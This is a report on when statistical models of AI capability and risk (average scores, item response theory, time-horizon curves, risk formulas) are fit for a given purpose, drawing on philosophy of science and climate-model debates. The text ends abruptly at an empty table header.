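# Fitness for purpose of models of AI capability and risk

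## What is a capability model, and what questions is it built to answer?

A capability model is a simplified representation used to draw conclusions from an AI system's test results about what the system can do or what harm it could cause. Most are statistical, and some are very simple. For example, the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics test is a capability model when someone uses it as a measure of mathematical skill. People build capability models to answer particular questions, such as which system to buy, how good systems will be in two years, or whether a system could help someone make a weapon. They leave out whatever doesn't matter to the question. A capability model's fitness for purpose is how well it answers a given user's question.

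### The system and the model of it

The word "model" has two uses in this field. Engineers use it for a trained network, such as a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scientists also use it for a representation of something else, as a map represents a coastline. In this report, "system" means the thing under test, such as a language model together with its tools, and "capability model" means a representation of what that system can do. For example, GPT-4 is a system, and a numerical estimate of its mathematical ability is part of a capability model, which a statistician could replace without changing GPT-4.

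Where the system ends is partly a matter of convention. A bare language model turns a list of tokens (word fragments) into scores for the next token. To get usable text from it, evaluators have to add a prompt and a procedure for picking tokens, and commercial products often add tools and content filters. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ascribe capabilities only to the core network and treat everything else as background conditions, because evaluators vary these things from test to test. They allow that a feature that never varies may count as part of what has the capability. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, the network can still produce such answers, but the network plus its filter cannot. A company asking whether its product is safe to sell would therefore have to test something different from an agency asking what a thief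 could do with the stolen network.

### From a score to a capability

A score records a system's result on one occasion. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats it as the joint product of the system, the version of the test, the prompting method, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date, plus some error. A larger computing budget, for example, may raise the score even though the system is the same. A claim about capability also covers other questions and other days, so it requires assumptions as well as the score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, which calls for an explicit theory of capability behind every evaluation, argue that results on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) are inferences, although they look like direct measurements.

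The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average gives no informed estimate of success on any single AIME problem, even for a reader who knows that the problem is very easy or very hard, and that it extrapolates poorly to other mathematics tests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to illustrate a better measure. A tester can raise the share of mazes that a system solves by adding small ones, but this doesn't change the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve, so that size is closer to being a property of the system. Measuring it takes more knowledge, because the tester must first understand what makes a maze hard.

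Harding and Sharadin adapt an old philosophical analysis of human abilities to explain what it means for a system to have a capability. Roughly, a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. The full definition requires a fixed way of turning the ability into test questions, each with a condition for success. The system then has the ability if, under some set of background conditions, the outputs best explained as directed at the task reliably succeed across the questions.

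The word "reliably" in this definition excludes luck, since a program that emits random tokens will occasionally answer any question correctly. The phrase "some set of background conditions" allows for abilities that appear with a good prompt but not with a clumsy one. In practice, this makes it easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because one good prompt is enough to establish the ability, while another prompt might still work after a hundred have failed.

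Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of whether a system is trying to do a task, which doesn't require it to have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells the system to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is correct, but the system would also give 57 for 24 plus 34, so it was not attempting addition. Answers memorised from training data fail in much the same way once the tester moves to unseen questions. Under this proposal, evaluators discard the non-attempts and measure the success rate among the rest. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves few irrelevant changes to test. A system that attempts only a narrow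 range of questions also provides little evidence. There are rival accounts too. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), for instance, defends one that does not require capabilities to exist as real things inside the system.

### Averages and item response theory

The average score is by far the most common capability model. Jo and Wilson trace it to classical test theory, developed in early twentieth-century psychology, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The theory assumes that the error averages to zero and is unrelated to the true score. Using a plain average also treats every question as equally informative. The average can describe performance on only the questions asked, or estimate performance on the wider population of questions from which they came. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026)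 estimate the two separately in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The average is easy to calculate and understand, and it needs no data on any other system.

Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school and university tests, drops the assumption that all questions are equally informative. Its usual formula is

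P(correct) = σ(aθ − b)

Here P(correct) is the probability that a system answers a given question correctly. The symbol θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. A system therefore has an even chance on a question when its ability equals b/a. Analysts can't observe θ, a or b directly, so they estimate them from a grid of which systems answered which questions correctly. This estimation is the method's weakest point when applied to AI, because human testing can draw on very large samples of people, while an AI evaluation may have only tens or hundreds of distinct systems. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026)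 warns that the estimates for each question can be much less precise as a result.

An invented example shows how the two capability models can disagree. A test has four questions, all with b = 0. Two are sharp, with a = 2, and two are blunt, with a = 0.5. System A gets both sharp questions right and both blunt ones wrong, and System B does the opposite. Each scores 50%, so by the average they are equals. Under item response theory, the best-fitting θ is the one at which the expected number of correct answers, each weighted by its a, matches the observed number:

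4σ(2θ) + σ(0.5θ) = 4 for System A, and 1 for System B

The solutions are θ ≈ 0.86 for System A and θ ≈ −0.86 for System B. Give both systems another sharp question, and the formula predicts an 85% chance of success for A and 15% for B, where the average would suggest 50% for each. The gap comes entirely from the unequal values of a. Had all four questions discriminated equally, only the number of correct answers would count, and the two systems would get the same θ whatever the difficulties were. (With four questions the standard error on each estimate is about 0.9, so nobody should bet much on a gap like this in a real test of that size.)

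Real data contain such pairs. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) took results from more than 3,000 language models and fitted a version of the formula that also allows for lucky guesses. Two of the models had the same accuracy, 83.3%, on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on questions that were harder and better at separating strong models from weak ones. Overall, accuracy and estimated ability agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 on one benchmark and 0.96 on another, but 23% and 31% of the models respectively moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy.

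Ten places is a small shift in a pool of that size. The average sorts strong systems from weak ones nearly as well, but the choice of capability model can decide the order of closely matched systems. There is some evidence that the new order is better. When Li and colleagues split WinoGrande in half at random and ranked the systems on each half, the two ability rankings correlated at 0.981 and the two accuracy rankings at 0.943. On the other four benchmarks, the gain was about 0.01 or less. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the ability and accuracy rankings differ more when the questions vary more in discrimination.

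### Curves and risk models

Other capability models fit a curve through many results and read a number off it. The best known is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a system's fitted success rate is 50%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the fit as an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The fit assumes a straight-line relationship between that logarithm and difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relax in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Analysts can then draw a second curve, of horizon against date, which appears to rise exponentially according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). Costa argues that extending such a curve to make a dated forecast requires at least three things that a score does not supply: a precisely stated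 target, a variable along which to project, and a rule for when the threshold counts as crossed. There may also be less data than the smooth curve suggests. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training), so a projection of horizons from compute using that record would rest on seven points.

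A risk model links capability to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the work in two parts: analysts first break a scenario into measurable steps that lead from a capability to real damage, and then put a number on each step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports a simple version:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

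A capability test directly informs only the first factor. If a test result raises that factor from 0.5 to 1, the estimated risk doubles, but the test doesn't show whether it doubles from one in a million or from one in ten. Values for the other factors have to come from other sources. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists structured expert judgement, records of past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke bad behaviour.

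### Who asks which question

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists many aims of evaluators, including quantifying capabilities, tracking progress, large-scale comparison, estimating risks, assuring safety and predicting whether future systems could cause catastrophic harm. Sorting these aims by the question somebody wants answered helps in judging whether a capability model suits its use.

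| Purpose | The question | Who typically asks it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | Which of these is better for the job? | Buyers choosing a product, researchers with a new method |
| Tracking a trend | How fast are systems improving? | Researchers, journalists, governments |
| Forecasting | What will systems be able to do by a given date? | Forecasters, policy planners |
| Finding weaknesses | Where does this system fail, and did the last change make it worse? | The engineers who build it |
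| Ruling out a danger | Can we be confident that it cannot do this harmful thing? | Developers before a release, regulators |
| Estimating harm | How likely is the damage, and how bad? | Risk analysts, regulators |
| Setting a limit | At what level must a developer stop or add safeguards? | Developers writing safety policies, lawmakers |

These questions have very different requirements. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe an engineer whose system drops 20 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, after a change to its training data. The engineer can tell that something has broken and act on it without any view about what MMLU measures, so a crude average is good enough. Ruling out a danger requires much more, because the claim is about the worst the system could do, not its typical performance. Burden, Tešić and colleagues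 (2025), who surveyed more than 125 evaluation papers in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, observe that safety testers therefore often look for extreme cases, and that failing to find a flaw does not show that a system is safe.

Limits are harder still, because they tend to build a judgement about harm into a capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition of "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a system without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The review marks the developer's policy down because it doesn't define "severe harm" or give probabilities. A test can establish that a system has reached such a level, but the policy does not specify how much danger that implies.

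These differences are easy to miss because people use the same terms for different questions. Developers and regulators ask whether a system is safe to deploy, while firms adopting AI ask whether it can take over particular tasks. Burden and colleagues note that both groups use the term "capability evaluations". They add that the European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks. El Filali and Bedar blame much of the current confusion over benchmarks on people treating separate objectives as interchangeable.

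People who had no part in producing the results then use them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that journalists covering AI progress draw on leaderboards and single benchmark scores. Jo and Wilson complain that people frequently reuse scores to support claims about generality, safety or progress without going back to the assumptions behind them. This happens because a headline has room for a score but not for the assumptions about question difficulty, prompts and computing budget. A buyer who reads only that Systems A and B both scored 50% will take whichever is cheaper. But if the buyer's work resembles the two sharp questions, and the fitted formula is right, one system would succeed more than five times as often as the other.

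## What does it mean for a model to be fit for a purpose?

Earth scientists had to decide what makes a model good enough well before AI evaluators did. By the early 1990s, modellers were predicting how radioactive waste would behave in a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and many described their computer models as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Their article changed how scientists discuss the subject, and this section's account of fitness for purpose developed partly from a disagreement with it.

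### Why a good match does not confirm a model

Verifying a model means proving it true, which Oreskes and colleagues argue is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics. A groundwater model isn't closed, because it needs values for the porosity of rock that nobody has fully measured and it averages over details smaller than its grid. Concluding that the model is true because its output matches the observations is a fallacy. Someone who always stays at home when it rains may also be at home on a sunny day, so finding them in doesn't show that it is raining. Similarly, different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel without anyone noticing.

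A model that matches past data may also fail to predict the future. An input error too small to affect a few decades of records can have a large effect over the life of a waste site, and conditions may change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers had checked against later events. None had predicted those events accurately. They conclude that a match can only "confirm" a model, meaning make it more probable, and that confirmation is always partial.

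Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares their worry about overconfidence but objects to this last step. Scientists usually know that a model is false before they compare it with any data, because they simplified it on purpose, so it makes little sense to ask how probable it is that the whole model is true. Treating a good match with data as confirmation of the whole model can also do harm, because people will then trust its other outputs too, including any that the simplifications have made inaccurate.

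The average test score ranks AI systems well despite its false assumption that all questions are equally informative, but that success is no reason to trust it to predict whether a system will solve a single hard problem. Parker therefore recommends testing whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, which it can be even if it is false.

### Adequacy and fitness

A purpose, in Parker's sense, is a goal, which for most models is to predict, explain or teach something. A goal may also include conditions on how the user reaches it, such as a requirement that a prediction be correct for roughly the right reasons. Many stated purposes are too vague to test a model against. For example, an evaluator who wants to "assess coding ability" has to decide what would count as success before asking whether a capability model achieves it.

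Parker gives two definitions of adequacy, one for a single use and one for a type of use:

- A model M is adequate for purpose P in an instance of use I if and only if using M in I achieves P.
- A model M is adequate for purpose P in uses of type C if and only if such uses are very likely to achieve P.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same procedure would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. To illustrate adequacy for a type of use, Parker gives the example of a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the sea will pass dangerous levels at certain places within 48 hours. The model is adequate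 for this if forecasters who follow their usual method in their usual circumstances (the power is on, the climate is like today's) would very likely predict correctly. A model that nobody ever uses can still meet this definition, because the definition concerns what would happen if forecasters used it.

Decisions about AI mostly depend on the second kind of adequacy, because a buyer or regulator has to choose before the outcome is known. A single success may also be luck, but luck is a poor explanation of success across a broad type of use, and Parker expects a model that succeeds so widely to have properties that help systematically. Evaluators can ask about use under ideal conditions, with expert users and a careful method, or under the conditions in which people actually use the model. A test that works well when its designers run it may not work for a buyer who copies one number from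 a leaderboard.

A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but many purposes can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent. For these, Parker ranks the possible achievements from the least that would be acceptable, P_min, to the most that anyone wants, P_max. The higher the achievement a model is adequate for, the fitter it is for the purpose. For example, if the purpose is to improve high-school students' knowledge of geography, a teaching model that almost always produces a large improvement is fitter than one that almost always produces a small one. Fitness depends on the result a user can almost always count on, so a model with better results on average can be less fit.

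### Five things that must suit one another

Philosophers who write about models have mostly asked how a model relates to its target, the thing it represents. Parker argues that this is only part of the matter. The model has to suit a target, a user, a method, the circumstances and a goal, all at once. Parker illustrates this with models that fail for reasons other than a poor likeness:

- A physical model for teaching is so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it. The trouble lies in the circumstances.
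- A set of equations is very accurate but so complex that its users can't see the explanation in it.
- A computer model contains a simplification that amplifies the usual errors in its starting data. With a different method of estimating the starting data, the same model might predict well.

An invented case shows how the scheme works for AI. Every night, a developer tests its system on 400 fresh programming tasks from a private pool, gives it one attempt at each, and reports the percentage solved. An engineer uses the score to catch faults in the latest version. A regulator then asks for the same results, hoping to rule out that a criminal could use the system to break into a hospital's network.

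| | Engineer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The latest version's success rate on short programming tasks | The most that anyone could get the system to do towards a break-in |
| User | Someone who knows the test and can read the failed answers | An official who sees a few percentages in a report |
| Method | One attempt per task, with the same prompt every night | The engineer's results, with no new tests |
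| Circumstances | Mistakes are cheap, and the engineer can rerun the test | Release is hard to undo, and criminals have months to try |
| Goal | Notice a fall of ten percentage points | Be confident that the system lacks the ability |

Suppose the system normally solves 60% of the tasks, and the engineer investigates whenever the score drops by more than five points overnight. The difference between two nights' scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this rule raises a false alarm on about 7% of nights and misses a real ten-point drop about 8% of the time. The engineer can check a false alarm with one more run, so the score is adequate for this purpose.

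Now suppose that on the pool's few security tasks, the closest thing in it to a break-in, the system succeeds in 2% of attempts. A criminal who can make 200 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98). Real attempts may be less independent, since a system often fails in the same way each time. Even so, the 2% figure could be accurate and still mislead a regulator, who might find it reassuring, because the engineer's method allows one attempt and the criminal can make many. The regulator could ask for a new run with 200 attempts per task. That would fix the method, but a short programming task would still be a different target from a break-in that takes several days.

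There is usually more than one way to build an adequate model. Parker notes that a predictive model can succeed because all its errors are small, or because it has large errors that reliably cancel. To find out whether a new drug works better than an old one, researchers might use mice or a simulation of the drug's chemistry, and both could be adequate although they have almost nothing in common.

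### How to find out whether a model is adequate

An evaluator can start with how the model is built, which can be enough to rule it out without running it. A climate model that doesn't represent currents and other motion inside the ocean can't show how those motions will change. In the hospital case, an evaluator could likewise reject a test that contains no security tasks. A model's construction can also count in its favour. Mice are more likely to be adequate for testing a drug if they share the relevant biochemistry with humans and are easy to keep in the laboratory.

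Engineers sometimes test a model's components against limits set in advance, for example that one component's results must stay within 5% of the observed values. Parker warns that a component can fail such a test without making the whole model inadequate, because another component may compensate for its errors.

The most convincing evidence usually comes from a direct test, in which an evaluator tries the model on a sample of the uses that matter and counts how often it achieves the purpose. To learn whether a model can forecast the output of a set of wind turbines to a given accuracy, the evaluator can compare its forecasts with the actual output on many days. The sample of days should be large and random, because the result is weaker evidence if the days happened to be easy to forecast. In the invented case, the engineer could plant faults in old versions of the system and see how often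 they show up in the score.

Direct tests are often impossible or unwise. No one wants to wait for a reactor to leak to learn whether a model predicts the spread of radioactive material, and a regulator can't wait for a hospital break-in. Evaluators then test the model indirectly, in other uses, and have to judge how far the results carry over. If a model of airborne material does well over flat ground, this is only weak evidence that it would do well near a reactor in the hills. (Reusing capability models raises the same difficulty, which comes up again later in this report.)

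How to combine all this evidence is the least developed part of the account. Parker describes a Dutch team that built a fast, simplified model of the Rhine delta to compare flood and water-supply policies up to 2100. The team could not test the model directly, because most of the climate scenarios will never happen. Instead, they checked its design, its speed, its fit to past observations and its agreement with more complex models. They also asked experts and local stakeholders whether its responses looked plausible. The model passed every check and the team judged it adequate, but Parker observes that they did not explain why passing those checks was enough.

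According to Parker, assessing a model's adequacy differs from measuring its accuracy in four ways. First, the evaluator has to consider users, method and circumstances as well as the target. Second, accuracy can be checked one feature at a time, but how much an error matters for adequacy depends on the rest of the model and on any corrections users make afterwards. Third, the evaluator may not know what result to expect from a test. An accurate model should match every observation, but an adequate one might have large errors that cancel, so a poor match on one variable is hard to interpret without some idea of how the model succeeds. Fourth, the setting of the test matters more. A weather model that is adequate with plentiful starting data may do badly when a tester gives it less.

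### The climate models that ran hot

Climate scientists recently had to make judgements of this kind about some of their best models. Research centres around the world pool their simulations in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose sixth phase is called CMIP6. Each model has a climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming it produces when carbon dioxide doubles. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 18% of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5°C. A review of evidence from past climates, modern observations and physics had put the real value between 2.2°C and 4.9°C with 90% confidence. Studies also found that the hottest models reproduced historical temperatures poorly. On average, the CMIP6 models have warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate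 models with observations*.

*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract on the episode, notes that these models had excellent pedigrees, represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and performed well on a range of measures. The usual practice, known as "model democracy", would have given every model equal weight.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave up this practice for global temperature in its 2021 report. The relevant chapter, *Future Global Climate* by Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, combined the projections with observations of past warming and an updated estimate of climate sensitivity. This lowered the estimate for 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario. But the chapter based its ranges for rainfall and snowfall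 over land on all the available CMIP6 models. The conference abstract presents this as adequacy for purpose in practice, since scientists discounted some models when estimating warming but not when estimating certain other variables.

The hot models are still worth keeping for some purposes. For example, future drought risk in the North American southwest is very uncertain, but Carbon Brief reports that the differences between models there have little to do with sensitivity. Discarding the hot models would lose information about drought without correcting any known fault. They are also useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. A change of method can even make them adequate for studying the effects of warming. Researchers can examine the rainfall each model projects when it reaches 2°C of warming, rather than in the year 2100. A model that warms too fast can still be used this way,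 although policymakers then need a separate estimate of when 2°C will arrive.

Not all of this episode was a careful matching of models to purposes. In *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) weighted models by how well they reproduced past global temperature and tested how this affected other predictions. The weighting improved predictions of global average precipitation, though these were perhaps overconfident, and of regional temperature in most places. Results for regional precipitation were mixed. The IPCC might therefore have gained by discounting the hot models for global precipitation too. Carbon Brief also complains that the IPCC supplied adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level, which left researchers on other topics with the raw models. Some of them probably kept the hot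 models because they had nothing better, not because they had shown that the models were adequate.

### Objections to the account

Katzav, a philosopher of climate science, doubts that scientists can usually establish as much as Parker's standard requires. To know which of a climate model's uncertain predictions to trust, they would have to work out what its past successes and failures imply. This is circular, because climate models are the main tool for working out anything quantitative about the climate. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), gives the example of a large system of Atlantic currents that might collapse. Models from around 2010 could simulate a collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times the best estimates of how much fresh water caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported way to estimate how this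 flaw affected the predictions, and the models' success with twentieth-century temperatures didn't help. Katzav would rather scientists ask whether a model's result is a "real possibility", which means, very roughly, that there is no good reason to rule it out.

Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose. If scientists can't show that a model is adequate for predicting the climate to within a stated margin, they can ask whether it is adequate for revealing real possibilities. If they can't show that either, they are ignorant, and a different theory of evaluation wouldn't help them. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (Dethier 2023) also criticises Katzav. As Katzav reports the argument, simplification alone is no reason to call a model unreliable, so critics must find specific grounds for distrust in each case. Katzav answers that the objection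 was to flaws that are known to be large and whose effects nobody can estimate, not to simplification as such.

Parker's reply successfully defends the framework, but it doesn't give users what they wanted. A regulator deciding whether to demand more tests may need to know only that a break-in is a real possibility, but one weighing that danger against a system's benefits needs some idea of how likely it is. Moving to an easier purpose is therefore legitimate only when the easier purpose still serves the decision. Oreskes and colleagues noticed this risk in 1994. A hydrologist had proposed relaxing a performance criterion, where necessary, to something more plausible yet still acceptable, and they asked who decides what is acceptable. They also objected to calling a waste model "adequate" for complying with regulations, because this assumes that the regulations are adequate. Parker's definitions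 contain no test of whether a purpose is worth achieving, so a capability model could be adequate for enforcing a foolish rule.

Parker answers other objections more easily. One is that the account suits applied science but is too narrow for research that aims only to represent something accurately. Parker replies that accurate representation can itself be a purpose, and that an evaluator can measure accuracy first and consider other uses later. Another objection is that it seems unfair to call a faithful model inadequate because its user is confused or the method is poor. But the verdict covers only that use, and it doesn't imply that the model is what needs changing. In the hospital case, the obvious remedy is a better method. People also want to know whether they will succeed with the method they have, even if it is flawed.

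A remaining objection is that the account treats convenience as equal in importance to accuracy, when accuracy ought to matter most and will matter even more as computers improve. Parker agrees that many purposes call for accurate models, but replies that people have limited time and understanding, which faster computers won't change. A model that its users can't run or interpret in time fails them as surely as an inaccurate one does. This seems right, but convenience is much easier to check than accuracy when accuracy can't be tested directly. An evaluator who knows exactly what a test costs, but can only guess how well it predicts break-ins, may give the cost too much weight.

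### How reliable is reliable enough?

Parker's definition requires that success be "very likely". Parker deliberately gives no number, because the right one depends partly on how much is at stake. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, develop this point using an example from the philosopher Richard Rudner, in which a factory tests a sample of belt buckles to decide whether the batch is free of defects. A modest sample is enough if the buckles will hold up trousers, but the factory should demand much stronger evidence if they are for car seat belts, since a mistake could kill someone.

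An early critic, Richard Jeffrey, found this puzzling because it seems to let a scientist accept and reject the same hypothesis at the same time. Lusk and Elliott resolve the puzzle by including the purpose in the claim. "The hypothesis that the batch is sound is adequate for making trouser belts" can be true while "the hypothesis that the batch is sound is adequate for making seat belts" is false.

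On Lusk and Elliott's view, values help to set a model's purpose and the conditions for achieving it, but whether the model meets those conditions is still a question of fact. This responds to some philosophers' objection that letting ethical and practical values into science seems to invite wishful thinking. Lusk and Elliott discuss a quick method of assessing toxic chemicals that the state of California tried. It made slightly more mistakes than the standard method, both by judging safe chemicals harmful and by judging harmful ones safe, but it was vastly faster. The standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on sale while they waited for assessment. Effective regulation requires sufficient speed as well as sufficient accuracy, so the less accurate method may be fitter for that purpose.

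The required reliability can also change which of two models is fitter. Suppose two invented models forecast a benchmark score one year ahead, with these chances of coming close:

| | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 60% |
| Model B | 94% | 90% |

Which of the two models a user should prefer depends on the reliability they need, even though the models and their errors stay the same. A journalist who accepts 90% reliability should prefer Model B, because it is adequate for forecasts to within 5 points and Model A is adequate only to within 10. An official who needs 95% reliability should prefer Model A, because Model B is not adequate at that level even to within 10 points.

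Higher stakes make adequacy harder to demonstrate as well. If every trial in a direct test succeeds, it takes 59 independent trials to be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 95%. For a success rate of 99% it takes 299, and for 99.9% it takes 2,995. A single failure raises these numbers. Someone who stands to lose a lot by wrongly trusting a model should ask for more than 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the 299 trials become 459. An engineer can create hundreds of trials by planting faults in old versions of a system, but a regulator who wanted 2,995 trials of a test for dangerous hacking ability would need that many different AI systems whose hacking ability was already known.

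## Which simplifications does a capability model make, and when do they do harm?

In the hospital example, the engineer and the regulator read the same score, but simplifications that did the engineer no harm could have badly misled the regulator. Philosophers of science call such simplifications idealisations, meaning assumptions that a modeller deliberately makes while knowing they are false of the thing represented. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, calls them "strategic falsehoods" and separates them from errors, lies and hypotheses. Scientists drop a hypothesis when they find that it is false. But pointing out that no surface is frictionless is no objection to a model that assumes one, because everyone already knows this.

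A model can simplify by leaving something out or by assuming something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates the difference with a model of the planets that ignores most of their properties (an omission) and treats them as perfect spheres (a distortion). An average test score does both, because it omits how long the system took and treats all questions as equally informative when they aren't.

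### Three kinds of idealisation

The philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted idealisations by the reason for making them in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, summarise the three kinds with examples:

- Galilean idealisation makes a problem tractable. Galileo wanted to study falling bodies without air resistance but had no vacuum, so he used the least resistance available and treated it as none. Scientists should remove such a distortion once they have the means.
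- Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, assumes that molecules never collide. At low pressure, collisions don't affect the predictions, so there is no reason to put them back.
- Multiple-models idealisation uses several incompatible models because no single one serves every goal. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three models that make different false assumptions, having found that this gives the most accurate predictions.

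Rohwer and Rice argue that there is a fourth kind of simplification, found in models that don't represent any real case and only show that something could happen. Capability models seldom serve that purpose, because their users want to know about a particular system.

The same assumption can be a different kind of simplification depending on why an analyst makes it. An analyst with results from only 20 systems may summarise each system with a single ability number because the data can't support more. Another may do so because they believe one general ability causes most of the differences between systems. The first analyst should add abilities to the model when more data arrive, while the second needs evidence now that other abilities hardly matter.

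Mäki makes a related point about what an idealisation commits its user to. Economists who assume a country with no foreign trade aren't claiming that such a country exists. They may be making any of four other claims, which could be true. Applied to a benchmark that words each question in only one way, the claims would be:

- Negligibility: the effect of wording is too small to matter for this purpose.
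- Applicability: the result holds only for systems that wording hardly affects.
- Tractability: using one wording makes the test affordable.
- Early step: a later version will use more wordings.

Only the first two are reasons to rely on the score. The other two explain why the tester took a shortcut, but evaluators often use them to defend the result.

### Levins's trade-off

Weisberg took the idea of multiple models largely from the ecologist Richard Levins. A faithful model of an ecosystem, according to Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if a computer could solve the equations, nobody would understand the answer. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and they would like the result to be general (it covers many cases),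 realistic (its assumptions match the processes at work) and precise (it gives exact predictions). Levins argued that they can't maximise all three, and described three strategies, each of which gives up one. Capability models offer rough parallels:

| Given up | Levins's example | A comparable capability model |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Short-term predictions for one fish population | A test built from one firm's own customer emails |
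| Realism | Universal predator–prey equations that ignore time lags | A single ability number fitted across many benchmarks |
| Precision | Graphs that show only whether a quantity rises or falls | A finding that systems succeed less often on longer tasks |

According to *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that in some cases these properties can't vary independently of one another, which would undermine a necessary trade-off. Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that his original claim was about maximising. A poor model can improve in all three respects at once, but as it gets better, fewer such improvements remain, and eventually any gain in one respect means a loss in another. Weisberg reports in *Validating Idealized Models* that Levins's particular trade-off is still controversial, but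 that most writers accept that some trade-offs are real. It is unclear how much such trade-offs constrain AI evaluators. Many benchmarks are probably still poor enough to improve in every respect.

### Why a false assumption can suit one question and spoil another

The founders of population genetics assumed that the environment never changes, although they knew that it does. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between the effects of those two constant values, so modelling the variation would have complicated the work without changing the answer. Later biologists asked whether a changing environment could itself reduce genetic variety, and the old assumption was useless for that question. They assumed instead that the environment varies randomly, with each year unrelated to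 the last. That assumption worked until they asked whether selection helps a population to keep up with its environment, because no population can track changes that have no pattern. Levins concludes that nobody can rank models by realism in general, because an assumption that is realistic enough for one question may be useless for another.

An omission can also be harmless for one question and harmful for another. Weisberg compares two models of the beech forests that once covered central Europe. The simpler one is a grid whose squares pass from open ground to birch, then mixed woodland, then mature beech. When an old beech falls, sunlight may kill its neighbour to the north. The grid soon becomes patchy from a random start, which is enough to suggest how real forests became patchy. But the model leaves out tree height and storms, so it can't be used to estimate how long a forest takes to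 recover from a storm. The second model adds four layers of height and winds that fell the tallest trees, and it gives a recovery time of about 100 years.

Adding detail can make a model more misleading. Levins notes that a model with a single variable for "nutrients" is realistic enough for plants, but one that lists only zinc and magnesium is misleading because it implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, if a user's work depends on reasoning about people, an evaluator who splits "reasoning" into arithmetic and logic may mislead them more than one who leaves it whole.

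### Common idealisations in capability models

Most capability models share a few statistical assumptions. Each tends to mislead in a particular way:

| Assumption | Where it usually does little harm | How it misleads elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
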